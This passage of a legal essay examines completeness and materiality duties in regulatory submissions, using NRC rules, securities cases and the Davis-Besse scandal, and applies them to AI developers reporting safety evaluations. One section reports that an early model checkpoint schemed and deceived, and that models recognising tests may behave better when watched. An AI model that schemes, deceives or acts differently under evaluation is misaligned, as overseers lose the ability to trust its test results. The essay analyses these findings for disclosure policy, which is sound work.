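Section 186 also posed a legal problem because, read literally, it covers false statements only in licence applications and in formal answers that the NRC has demanded. It might not cover a remark to an inspector or a record in a company's files. Other accuracy requirements were scattered through the regulations and varied with the type of licence. The new rule drew on the NRC's wider powers under the act, so its validity did not depend on a broad reading of the word "statement". Section 186 also allows the NRC to revoke a licence for breaking any of its regulations, so the NRC could now revoke a licence over an omission without having to treat the omission as a false statement.

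Paragraph (a) of section 50.9 requires that information be "complete and accurate in all material respects". It applies to whatever an applicant or licensee provides to the NRC, and to any records the NRC requires it to keep. It does not mention intent or knowledge. The commissioners said it put the North Anna standard into a regulation and created no new obligation.

Companies worried about how much work the completeness requirement would involve. One commenter predicted a "compliance nightmare" if the standard applied to internal files, such as quality assurance records, which are checked much less closely than documents sent to the regulator. The commissioners answered that required records had always had to reflect what the company did. Another commenter feared a strict reading of "completeness". The commissioners replied that reviewers often ask for more detail to understand a submission,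 and that such requests do not necessarily mean the company has broken the rule.

### What a company must volunteer

Paragraph (b), not paragraph (a), sets out when a company must contact the NRC. It requires an applicant or licensee to notify the NRC of information with "a significant implication for public health and safety or common defense and security" within two working days of identifying the information as significant. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company violates the paragraph "only if" it fails to report information it has identified as significant.

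This duty is narrower than the one the commissioners announced in 1976, when they wrote that information material to a licensing decision "must be passed on". Paragraph (b) lets the company decide what matters, a decision the 1976 standard left to the NRC.

The commissioners had two reasons for the change. First, companies should not have to predict what the NRC will consider material. Several commenters thought that even the narrower wording was vague, and that cautious companies would send the agency too much information. The commissioners replied that a company can be expected to know what it has itself recognised as significant. Second, the NRC had adopted more specific reporting rules since 1976, including Part 21 of its regulations, which covers equipment defects, and rules on events at operating reactors. Paragraph (b) was meant only for information that no other reporting rule covers.

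A company can avoid the duty to report under paragraph (b) by never reaching a conclusion. At North Anna, VEPCO's engineer heard about the faulting in 1970 but did not grasp its importance, so VEPCO had identified nothing that paragraph (b) would have required it to report. The safety report of April 1973, in which VEPCO denied any suspicion of faulting, would have violated paragraph (a). In the three years between, VEPCO would have broken the rule only if it made some other submission that was incomplete without the professor's warning.

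VEPCO's engineer made an honest mistake, but a company could get the same outcome on purpose by telling its engineers to record test results without comment, or by leaving a consultant's worrying draft unfinished. The commissioners anticipated some of this and said that the NRC would not have to take a company's word for whether it had recognised the significance of information. The NRC could use "objective indicia", meaning outward signs that the company had done so. An internal email that called a result dangerous would presumably be such a sign. These signs help the NRC when a company has recognised a danger and denies it, but are much less useful when the company made sure nobody assessed the information.

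The NRC's rule on defects, Part 21, does more to close this gap than paragraph (b), which contains no duty to review anything. Part 21 requires companies to evaluate certain departures from specification to find out whether they could create a serious safety hazard. The penalty guidance that the commissioners approved in 1987 accordingly treated failure to carry out a required review as a separate violation if a proper review would have led to a report.

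The stronger argument for the narrower duty is practical. A company preparing a submission knows which document it has to check and by when, whereas a duty to volunteer everything it should have recognised as significant would apply to all of its information all of the time. The argument that a company should not be punished for honestly misjudging a fact nobody had asked about is weaker, because paragraph (a) already exposes companies to penalties for honest mistakes in what they submit. A duty to evaluate specified kinds of warning sign would be a reasonable middle course, and Part 21 suggests that it is workable.

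If the AI developer with twelve cyberattack evaluations were subject to a rule like section 50.9, reporting only the nine reassuring scores would almost certainly violate paragraph (a). The report would be accurate but incomplete, because a reasonable reviewer should consider the three scores above the developer's own danger threshold. The regulator would not need to prove a trick, an intent to deceive or a misleading sentence, as prosecutors might under section 1001. Now suppose the developer ran those three tests after filing a complete report, with no further submission due. Only paragraph (b) could then require it to disclose the results, within two working days of identifying them as significant. The threshold would be strong evidence that it had identified them as significant. If the developer had never set a threshold, and had stored the scores without asking anyone to interpret them,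 it could plausibly say that it had identified nothing, and paragraph (b) would not require it to report them.

### Severity and penalties

The NRC sorts violations that are more than minor into four severity levels, from Level I, the most serious, to Level IV. Under the 1987 guidance, an incomplete submission could reach a given level because of either the company's state of mind or what the missing information would have changed. An omission was at Level II if a company official showed careless disregard for completeness, which is close to recklessness. It was also at Level II if the full facts would probably have led the NRC to take a different regulatory position or begin action against the licence. Level III covered omissions caused by officials' inadequate care, and those where the full facts would probably have prompted substantial further inquiry, such as an extra inspection. A company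 can violate paragraph (a) without fault, but fault affects how severely the NRC treats the omission.

Under the guidance, the NRC would generally take no enforcement action if a company promptly found and fixed an error before the NRC relied on it or raised a question. The NRC was also more lenient about unsworn oral statements, since people have less chance to check their facts when speaking.

The maximum civil penalty under the Atomic Energy Act is $372,240 per violation per day. The NRC left it unchanged in June 2026 instead of raising it for inflation, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026). If the NRC charged the maximum for a violation that lasted 30 days, the total would be about $11.2 million. The most serious cases can also lead to prosecution, as happened over corrosion at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio.

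The NRC issued 73 escalated enforcement actions, its more serious category, in 2024 and 71 in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). These figures cover all kinds of violations, many unrelated to submissions, so they do not show how often the NRC penalises omissions.

At the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia, a senior radiation protection technician falsified radiation and contamination surveys that the plant needed to protect its workers. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* lists this as a violation of paragraph (a) by the plant's operator. The false entries were in records that the company had to keep, so the paragraph covers more than formal submissions. The case also shows that one employee's dishonesty can put a company in violation.

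A separate regulation, 10 CFR 50.5, lets the NRC act against individuals. It covers employees and contractors as well as the companies that hold licences. It forbids deliberate misconduct that puts a licensee in violation, and deliberately submitting information known to be materially incomplete or inaccurate. A parallel rule covers hospitals and other users of radioactive material. In March 2025, the NRC applied that rule to a former radiation safety officer at Hartford Hospital who had deliberately submitted a report on a contamination spill with inaccurate survey results. The NRC issued him a Level III notice of violation, which is a formal finding rather than a fine.

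Companies can also settle with the NRC. In July 2025 the NRC resolved six apparent violations at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, after an incident in which a reactor valve was in the wrong position. The operator agreed in mediation to make wide-ranging corrections, and in return the NRC did not cite the violations or impose a fine. Such a settlement may improve safety faster than a contested penalty, but it does less to deter other companies.

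Contractors who make honest mistakes fall outside both rules, because section 50.9 binds only applicants and licensees and section 50.5 requires deliberate conduct. James Lieberman, a former NRC official, petitioned the agency in 2013 to extend the completeness duty to vendors and other contractors. The NRC acknowledges in *Requirement To Submit Complete and Accurate Information* that the 1987 rule did not address such companies when they send information to the agency themselves. The agency closed the petition in September 2019. It had found no immediate safety concern and said Lieberman had not shown how the gap would contribute to one (Schneidmiller 2019, *NRC Terminates Rulemaking on Regulatory Application Accuracy*). Licensees remain responsible for any contractor data they pass on, so the gap matters mainly when a vendor deals with the NRC directly.

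### The rewriting of nuclear regulation since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, through Executive Order 14300, to reform its regulations and license reactors faster. The reforms do not appear to have changed section 50.9. In October 2025 the section still had its original 1987 text, and none of the main changes the NRC has announced since then concerns it.

The first major change to reactor regulation under the order became final in October 2026. Applicants for commercial licences may now rely on analyses and test data from demonstration reactors run under the Departments of Energy and War. They must also identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Without this separate, specific completeness duty, an applicant could submit excellent results from a demonstration reactor and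 not mention that the commercial version would run hotter or stand on worse ground.

Other proposals could affect section 50.9 indirectly. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NRC proposed to revise its rules on reporting defects and nonemergency events and to reduce routine reporting. Paragraph (b) applies only where no other rule requires a report. If the NRC narrows those other rules, paragraph (b) will cover more of the information that companies hold, and the NRC will more often receive information only if the company has recognised that it matters.

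## Materiality: which omitted facts count

Section 1001 and the nuclear completeness rule cover an omitted fact only if it is material. American courts use two main tests of materiality. In criminal cases, a fact is material if it could have influenced the agency's decision. In securities cases, it is material if a reasonable investor would probably have thought it changed the available information as a whole. Neither test requires proof that the agency or investor would have decided differently.

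### Why no law can require everything

In 1969 National Industries, which owned 34% of TSC Industries, arranged to buy all of TSC's assets. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. A shareholder sued over facts the statement left out, and a federal appeals court held that material facts include everything a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court rejected that definition in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976) because it thought managers who feared liability under such a low threshold would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

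Even regulators with expert staff can receive more reports than they can review carefully. In 2009 the FDA entered nearly 500,000 adverse event reports into its database, according to a Supreme Court opinion quoted in the National Law Review. That is about 2,000 per working day. If companies sent ten times as many, the agency's staff would be more likely to miss the few that matter.

The risk of overloading a regulator is a better reason to omit an AI evaluation's transcripts than to omit its score. A single evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts, and few regulators would want them all, but a table listing every evaluation and its score might fill only a few pages.

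### Capable of influencing the decision

In *U.S. v. Gaudin* (1995), the Supreme Court used a definition that both sides accepted, under which a statement is material if it has "a natural tendency to influence", or is "capable of influencing", the decision of the body that receives it. Prosecutors had charged Michael Gaudin under section 1001 with lying on the housing department's forms. He bought rental houses, renovated them, obtained inflated appraisals and sold them to friends or relatives, who took out government-insured mortgages. He then bought the houses back and took over the loans. Twenty-nine of these deals ended in default.

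Prosecutors do not have to show that the false statement influenced anyone. The U.S. Department of Justice's *911. Materiality*, archived guidance for prosecutors, states that the capacity to influence is enough. A company therefore has no defence merely because the regulator ignored its false statement, saw through it or would have approved the product anyway. This seems right, because if the law required actual influence, a company would escape liability whenever an official caught the lie, and many other cases would depend on an official's guess about what they would otherwise have done.

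The test excludes some falsehoods. In *Kungys v. United States* (1988), a man had given a false date and place of birth when he applied for American citizenship. The Supreme Court held that the government had not proved these facts material, because it had not shown that they bore on whether he qualified. The Department of Justice similarly distinguishes material facts from merely relevant ones, which relate to the issue but may carry no weight. However, a fact can be material even if it only strengthens or weakens the evidence on a side issue, and most omitted safety tests would do at least that.

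The test also assumes that the agency has a decision to make. In *United States v. Abrahem*, a federal appeals court first established what the defendant had said and what the agency was trying to decide. Both are easy to establish when a company applies for a licence. If an AI developer only has to file a report that needs no approval, prosecutors would have to identify another decision, such as whether to open an investigation.

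Companies cannot be certain in advance which facts a court will treat as material. In United States v. Gaudin, the trial judge told the jury that Gaudin's statements were material, but the Supreme Court held that the jury had to decide this for itself. According to the Department of Justice, the best evidence of materiality usually comes from the officials who make the decision at issue. A regulator can reduce the uncertainty by announcing which kinds of results it considers.

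A legislature can also create an offence without a materiality requirement. The Supreme Court held in *US v Wells* (1997) that section 1014, the bank-fraud provision later at issue in *Thompson*, has none. That is workable for lies, since people can avoid telling even trivial ones, but it would put every company in breach of a general duty of completeness.

### The "total mix" of information

In *TSC*, the Supreme Court replaced "might" with a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider the omitted fact important. Put another way, the fact must be likely to have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. This is a higher bar than "capable of influencing". Like the NRC in the North Anna case, the Court also based its test on a hypothetical reasonable reader rather than a particular agency.

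The total mix includes what the reader already knows. The statement to TSC's shareholders did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board. But it disclosed that National owned 34% of the shares and had nominated five of the ten directors, so the Court could not say his chairmanship was obviously important.

The statement also cited an investment bank's opinion that shareholders would receive a "substantial premium" over the market price. Part of the payment was in warrants to buy National's shares, which the bank had valued at about $3.50 each although they were trading at $5.25. The appeals court calculated that the lower value would shrink the premium on TSC's common stock from 22% to 2%. The companies replied that the premium was still 14% at the share prices of early October, when they had set the terms. The Supreme Court left it to a jury to decide whether shareholders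 had been misled. A figure that is accurate on one baseline can be misleading on another, so a company may need to disclose how it calculated the figure.

The Court added that judges should resolve doubts about importance in favour of the shareholders, partly because managers control what goes into the statement. This reasoning applies at least as strongly to a safety regulator, which often cannot get the information elsewhere. Courts may have to choose between the two tests when interpreting "materially" in the California and New York AI laws.

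### Matrixx and the reports of lost smell

Safety evidence often consists of a few worrying reports that prove nothing by themselves. The Supreme Court considered such reports in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), a securities fraud case.

Matrixx sold Zicam, a zinc-based cold remedy applied inside the nose. Zicam products brought in about 70% of the company's sales. From 1999 to 2003, Matrixx received between 12 and 23 reports of users who had lost their sense of smell, according to Brecher's law journal article *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2012). Some reports came from medical researchers, two of whom pointed the company to earlier studies linking zinc in the nose to loss of smell. Another researcher, Bruce Jafek, presented findings on ten users who had felt severe burning and then lost their sense of smell. Matrixx refused to let him name Zicam in the presentation.

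Meanwhile the company told investors to expect rapid growth. In November 2003 it warned them that lawsuits over its products could be costly, without mentioning that a Zicam user had already sued. When journalists reported the problem early in 2004, Matrixx called the allegations "completely unfounded and misleading" and said that no clinical trial of such products had produced a report of lost smell. It had not itself studied whether Zicam caused the problem. After a television report on 6 February, the share price fell from $13.05 to $9.94.

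Investors sued under Rule 10b-5, which covers half-truths. Matrixx argued that the reports could not be material unless there were enough of them to show a statistically significant link. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme at most one time in 20. The company's argument had some force. According to The New York Times, its lawyer told the justices that drug companies receive anecdotal reports of harm almost daily. Colds can also dull the sense of smell. Three federal appeals courts had also accepted a significance test. In one of their cases, Brecher notes, a drug company told investors only after ten patients had died, and the court held that it had no duty to tell them sooner.

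The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the proposed rule. It had held in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) that any rule making one fact decisive will cover too much or too little. Doctors and regulators often act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so a reasonable investor might too. The FDA, for instance, considers whether a biological mechanism is plausible and how serious the harm is compared with the disease.

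But the Court did not make every report material. The Congressional Research Service's *Duty to Disclose to Shareholders* (2011) quotes the Court's statement that "something more is needed" than the mere existence of reports, which can come from their "source, content, and context". In this case, some reports came from medical professionals, and the content included a plausible biological link. As for context, the company depended on one product, whose users could easily switch to another cold remedy if they feared losing their sense of smell.

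The ruling only allowed the lawsuit to proceed. As Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* points out, the Court did not have to decide whether Zicam causes loss of smell. It also did not require companies to publish all material facts. Matrixx had to disclose the reports because its reassuring statements were misleading without them. Pink Sheet's *Adverse Events Disclosures May Increase After Supreme Court Ruling Against Matrixx* told drug companies that they could limit what they must disclose by limiting what they say. A company with a duty of completeness to a regulator loses most of that freedom because it cannot avoid the subject.

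Brecher agrees with the result but criticises "something more" as too vague. Companies may not know when to disclose, and cautious ones may tell investors too much. These are real drawbacks, but a significance test would have been worse because it would have rewarded Matrixx for not investigating. A handful of reports rarely becomes statistically significant until somebody runs a proper study, and the company could choose not to run one. The FDA's warning letter, *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. AKA Zicam LLC 6/16/09* (2009), cited more than 130 reports of lost smell.

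### A few alarming but inconclusive results

Suppose a developer gives its new AI model 40 attempts at a dangerous laboratory task and it succeeds twice, while the previous model failed all 40 of its attempts. If the two models were equally capable, both successes would come from the new model by chance about one time in four. The difference is far from statistically significant, so under Matrixx's proposed rule the developer could omit the two successes.

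Under the Court's approach, whether the two successes were material would depend on who ran the test, what the successes were and what else the developer knew. Two complete, workable procedures confirmed by an outside biologist would very probably be material, while two garbled answers that an automated grader had marked as correct might not be.

Materiality also depends on the size of the possible harm. Under *Basic*, courts weigh both the probability of an uncertain event and its magnitude. The case concerned a possible merger, but the same reasoning makes weak evidence of a catastrophe more important than equally weak evidence of a minor fault.

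A clean result can also be inconclusive. If a model behaves dangerously in one conversation out of 1,000, a test of 300 conversations will miss the behaviour about 74% of the time. A developer that reports "no dangerous behaviour observed" should therefore state how many conversations it tested.

### How accurate results can mislead

Suppose a model is exactly at a danger threshold, so that each independent test has a 50% chance of giving a reassuring result. If the developer runs five tests, the probability of at least one reassuring result is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The developer can then report that result accurately and omit the rest.

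| Tests run | Chance of at least one reassuring result | Chance that every result is reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Even a clearly dangerous model would likely produce a reassuring result to report if it were tested enough times. If each test had only a 20% chance of a reassuring result, five tests would yield at least one 67% of the time, and ten tests would do so 89% of the time.

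If the developer must list every result, running more tests no longer helps it look safe. With five tests, the borderline model has only a 3% chance of passing them all. The developer can still repeat a test until the model passes, but the regulator will see the earlier failures.

The same arithmetic applies to the example of the twelve cyberattack evaluations, nine of them reassuring. The borderline model gives a reassuring result 50% of the time, and a safer model might do so 90% of the time. A regulator who sees nine reassuring scores, and believes there were only nine tests, will calculate that the safer model was (0.9 ÷ 0.5)⁹, or about 198, times as likely to produce them. Each of the three alarming scores multiplies that ratio by 0.1 ÷ 0.5, so including them all reduces it to about 1.6. The full results therefore tell the regulator very little about which kind of model it has.

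These figures assume that the tests are independent. Real evaluations often share questions, tools or graders, so their results tend to rise and fall together, which makes extra tests less useful to a developer looking for a good score to report. A developer can also dispute what counts as a test, for example by calling a run with a bad score a pilot. A rule that requires developers to report every result would have to define a test, preferably by something the developer records before seeing the score.

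When a developer reports selectively, a regulator must also decide whether to judge the omitted results one by one or together. Each of the three missing scores might look minor beside nine good ones. The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), a case about prosecutors who withhold evidence that favours the defendant. It held that courts must consider the withheld evidence as a whole, and that prosecutors must gauge its combined effect because only they can know what they have not disclosed. Likewise, only an AI developer can know what it has left out, so a regulator should judge its omissions together too.

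### Four hard cases in AI testing

Developers often test checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested one such checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic published this advice in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), the document describing the models' safety tests, and reported that further training had largely fixed the problem.

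Such a result can be material even if the developer argues that nobody will use the early version and that training exists to remove faults. The released model is built from the early one, and the later training may have taught it to hide the behaviour instead of removing it. The result is clearly material if nobody has repeated the test on the final model, because it is the best evidence available. If the final model has passed the same test, the early failure matters less, but a regulator might still want to know what the developer changed.

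The next difficulty arises when a model appears to recognise that it is being tested. Apollo examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found that their outputs often stated that the model was in a test. According to the system card Anthropic published in February 2026, Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour but gave no formal assessment, because it thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments.

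If a developer reported a model's good behaviour but left out its remarks about being tested, the report would be a half-truth, much like giving the number of patients who left a trial without the reason. The remarks might be immaterial if noticing an obviously artificial test made no difference to the model's behaviour, which can be checked. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising tests increased misbehaviour in some cases. After such a finding, it would be hard to call the remarks immaterial. A developer that wants to discard an alarming result because the model knew the danger was fictional should report the result with that explanation, so that the regulator can judge it.

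A failed attempt to draw out a dangerous capability suggests that a model is safe, so developers have little reason to hide it, but they may be tempted to omit how hard they tried. That omission matters because a failure after months of expert work is strong evidence of safety, whereas a failure after two days with a broken tool is almost none. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the effort as well as the result: OpenAI researchers deliberately trained the company's gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and it still fell short of the level that OpenAI classes as high risk.

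When a developer cites a failed attempt as evidence, the time, staff and computing power it used in that attempt are material. Developers can fairly object that somebody could always have tried harder, and that no report can list every method they did not use, but they can state the resources they did use. A near miss is probably material too, because it suggests that a slightly better attempt would succeed.

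The last case is an internal memo by an employee who thinks the developer's safety conclusion is wrong. Developers sometimes publish disagreement voluntarily. For example, Anthropic released its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk with reviews by an internal team and by METR, an independent evaluator, which accepted the overall conclusion but disputed parts of the argument. A private memo may reveal more, and its author may know things that no outsider could discover. Under *Matrixx*, the person who ran the evaluation would be an unusually good source for a warning.

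On the other side, a large company will nearly always have somebody who disagrees, and a regulator could waste time on objections that colleagues have already answered. Employees may also stop writing frank memos if they expect a regulator to read them. That second worry is serious, but it concerns whether the law should compel disclosure, not whether a memo could influence a decision. A memo that only expresses unease may carry little weight. One that identifies a faulty grader or an unreported result is material, and so is a well-founded objection if the submission claims that the company's experts all agree. To protect frank discussion, a legislature could let the company keep the memo private but still require it to submit the facts the memo contains.

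## Fault: what the company must have known

A company can omit a material fact from a submission even if none of the people who wrote it knew that fact. Whether the company broke the law depends on the level of fault the law requires. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio is a useful case because its owner paid record penalties over misleading answers to the NRC, while a jury and an NRC licensing board reached opposite results about the same engineer.

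### From wilful to strict liability

| Fault | Example | What the government must prove about state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Wilful | Section 1001 | The person knew the statement was false, or knew they were hiding a material fact, and knew that this was unlawful |
| Knowing | The NRC's deliberate misconduct rule, 10 CFR 50.5 | The person deliberately submitted information they knew to be incomplete or inaccurate |
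| Negligent | Civil penalties under the Consumer Product Safety Act | A reasonable company taking due care would have known |
| None (strict liability) | The NRC's completeness rule, 10 CFR 50.9(a) | Nothing, as long as the information was materially incomplete or inaccurate |

A statute that penalises "knowing" violations can still apply a negligence standard. The Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to report dangerous defects and penalises those who "knowingly" fail to do so, but it defines that word to include knowledge a reasonable person would have gained by taking due care.

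Recklessness lies between knowledge and negligence. A reckless person sees a serious risk that a submission is wrong and sends it anyway. The NRC calls this "careless disregard". The agency considered including careless disregard in the deliberate misconduct rule but dropped the idea in 1991 after public comments.

An agency usually has to prove only that fault is more likely than not, which is a much easier standard to meet than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

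### The hole in the reactor head

FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company ran the Davis-Besse nuclear plant on Lake Erie. The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel if it leaks. A steel head 6.5 inches thick covers the reactor, and 69 nozzles pass through it. In 2001 a similar plant in South Carolina turned out to have cracks running around its nozzles, which could have let a nozzle blow out of the head. That August the NRC asked the operators of plants at risk to describe their recent inspections, including anything that had obstructed the view. It wanted them to inspect again by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the plant shut down for refuelling in April 2002.

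FirstEnergy made its case in letters and meetings that autumn. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit described them in an opinion that the NRC (2010) attached to a later filing. Inspectors had pushed a camera through small holes around the head, but crusts of boric acid had blocked much of their view. A government expert who reviewed the videos counted far fewer visible nozzles than FirstEnergy had reported.

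| Inspection | Nozzles FirstEnergy reported viewing | Nozzles visible on video | Nozzles visible well enough for the check the NRC wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

FirstEnergy did not say whether "viewed" meant a view good enough to find a leak, so its totals would have been half-truths even if they had been correct.

The 1996 figure mattered most because FirstEnergy argued that if the nozzles had been sound that May, a crack would need another seven and a half years to reach a dangerous size. The NRC let the reactor run until 16 February 2002. During the inspection that followed, a cracked nozzle moved, and workers discovered by chance that acid had eaten a cavity the size of a football into the head, leaving only a stainless steel lining about a quarter to three-eighths of an inch thick.

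In April 2005 the NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, its largest penalty ever. The fine covered both the operation of the damaged reactor and the faulty information. The NRC (2006) later said that the company's failure to ensure its information was complete was central to the matter.

In January 2006 FirstEnergy also signed a deferred prosecution agreement worth $28 million in penalties, restitution and community service. The Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) states that the company admitted the government could prove that its employees, acting on its behalf, had knowingly made false representations. The Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) reported that the company could not pass either payment on to its customers. The $28 million was about 3% of the $878 million annual income given in The Vindicator's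 *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine*. Congressman Dennis Kucinich called the penalty "a slap on the wrist" and complained that prosecutors had indicted only mid-level staff.

Prosecutors had charged three people: David Geisen, who managed design engineering; Andrew Siemaszko, a systems engineer; and Rodney Cook, a contractor who coordinated the replies. A jury convicted Geisen and acquitted Cook. In August 2008 another jury convicted Siemaszko of concealment and two other counts but acquitted him of two counts of making false statements, according to Claims Journal's *Jury* (2008). Four other employees signed their own deferred prosecution agreements.

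### How a fact gets lost between authors

In his draft account of past inspections for the first letter, Siemaszko wrote that the 2000 inspection had covered 95% of the nozzles. Prasoon Goyal, the engineer who had overseen the 1996 inspection, questioned this, so Siemaszko changed the figure to a "majority". When Cook asked what that meant, Siemaszko said 90%, and Goyal objected again. The letter that FirstEnergy sent still claimed that the narrow gap above the head did not impede inspection.

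Employees who contributed to or reviewed a letter signed a cover page called a green sheet. Goyal thought the first letter overstated the inspections, but eventually signed. Geisen signed for himself and for his supervisor. He testified that he would have checked the passages about the plant's design and made sure the right members of his staff had signed. Each signer could therefore have been relying partly on other people's signatures.

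For a later letter, Siemaszko completed a table covering the 1996 inspection, although he had not seen the reactor head that year. Geisen wrote captions for the photographs. In one, he stated that FirstEnergy had verified that a pile of boric acid was not wet or active. Geisen testified that he heard this from Siemaszko, who had been recalling a conversation with somebody else.

Goyal knew about the deposits and warned his colleagues. If he had left the company before 2001, everyone who wrote the letters might have honestly repeated what a colleague told them. The letters would have been just as wrong, and the videos that contradicted them would still have been in the company's files.

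### Adding up what employees know

A company is normally guilty of a federal crime if an employee commits it in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. This rule is hard to apply when one employee writes the submission and another knows the missing fact, because neither has committed the whole offence.

The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, offered a solution in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for a smaller amount, and the bank filed no reports at the time. The trial judge told the jury to add together what the employees knew, so that if one knew one part of the reporting requirement, another a second part and another a third, the bank knew them all. The First Circuit approved this instruction,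 reasoning that companies divide up knowledge as they divide up work.

Critics object that combining employees' knowledge can make a company guilty although nobody in it did anything wrong, since employees who each know one fact may not see what the facts mean together. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in a 1997 law review article that courts had made too much of the First Circuit's decision, which they saw as one about a bank that chose not to know. The First Circuit also required proof of wilfulness, and found it partly in the bank's indifference to its duties. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit refused to let a jury combine employees' innocent knowledge to hold a contractor liable for false claims on the government.

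The critics are right about crimes that require wilfulness. Although a jury can add up facts known to different people, it cannot find that the company knew it was doing wrong if each of those people thought they were acting properly. The First Circuit's concern about divided knowledge is still a good reason for civil liability that does not depend on knowledge.

### Geisen's two cases

FirstEnergy admitted that its employees had known the statements were false, so prosecutors could reach an agreement with the company without combining what different employees knew. At Geisen's trial in 2007, they had to prove his own state of mind. Geisen accepted that the statements were false but said that he had trusted his colleagues.

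The evidence against Geisen was largely circumstantial. Goyal had emailed him about the need to clean the head and the difficulty of inspecting it. In 2000 Siemaszko had put a hold on restarting the reactor until workers removed the deposits, and Geisen had lifted it on the basis that they would do so, but they never finished. An NRC investigator also testified, from his notes of an interview, that Geisen had admitted watching the inspection videos in August 2001, before the first letter. Geisen denied having reviewed them by the time he wrote the captions.

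The judge told the jurors they could convict Geisen if he knew the statements were false or if he was deliberately ignorant. Deliberate ignorance, also called wilful blindness, required him to be aware of a high probability that the submissions were false or hid material facts. Carelessness or foolishness was not enough. The jury convicted him on three of five counts without specifying which theory it accepted. His sentence included four months of home confinement, three years of probation and a $7,500 fine, according to the Justice Department's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008).

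Geisen argued on appeal that the government was punishing him for what he should have known, and attributing to him whatever FirstEnergy knew. The Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions in 2010, finding enough evidence for either theory. Geisen had prepared a slide saying that videos confirmed the nozzles were free of telltale deposits before Siemaszko finished his table of what the videos showed. He had also written his captions without consulting the people who did the inspections.

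Meanwhile the NRC had banned Geisen from the nuclear industry for five years under its deliberate misconduct rule. He challenged the ban, and after a five-day hearing a licensing board ruled for him in 2009 by two votes to one. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys' Fees)* (2011) explains that the board held that the NRC's staff had failed to show he probably knew the statements were false, but did not find that he was unaware of it.

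The agency lost despite having the lower standard of proof, partly because the board weighed the evidence for itself. The majority gave no weight to the investigator's notes about the videos, because the notes conflicted with other evidence of what Geisen had been doing that August. The dissenting judge thought the documents Geisen admitted reading were enough to prove knowledge. The NRC's commissioners upheld the majority in 2010 but said the case could plausibly have gone the other way.

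The other reason is that the NRC's rule covers only actual knowledge. The jury might have convicted Geisen for deliberate ignorance, so the board could not treat the verdict as proof that he knew. The two outcomes are consistent because Geisen may have strongly suspected that the answers were wrong and decided not to check.

### When not looking counts as knowing

In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. Someone who merely runs a serious risk is reckless, and someone who should have known but did not is negligent. In that case, Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patent problems without telling him about the copying.

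*Global-Tech* was a civil patent case, but it drew its definition of willful blindness from criminal law, and courts have since used it in criminal cases. Its requirement of deliberate action could matter a great deal for omissions. Pentalpha withheld a fact from its own lawyer, which is clearly an action. It is less clear that Geisen acted when he didn't watch videos or ask colleagues.

After losing to Geisen, the NRC proposed in 2014 to add deliberate ignorance to its rule. Five of the six commenters opposed this, including the industry's trade association and a group of criminal defence lawyers. They thought officials could not reliably distinguish deliberate ignorance from recklessness or negligence. Only James Lieberman, the former official who had also petitioned the NRC about contractors, supported the change.

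In *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), the NRC's commissioners abandoned the proposal. They still thought their definition was correct, but agreed that it would be hard to apply. They also expected few cases in which the evidence proved deliberate ignorance but not knowledge. The second reason is weaker, because a person who avoids written conclusions leaves less evidence of either, and the NRC may never hear of the best-hidden cases. The harm from the decision is limited, since the NRC can still penalise the company without proving knowledge.

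### Holding senior officers responsible

Bad news often doesn't reach senior managers, which makes it hard to prove that they knew. American food and drug law avoids this problem through the responsible-officer doctrine. In *United States v. Park* (1975), FDA inspectors had found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Acme's president, John Park. The government had to show only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. An officer can argue in defense that they were powerless to prevent the violation.

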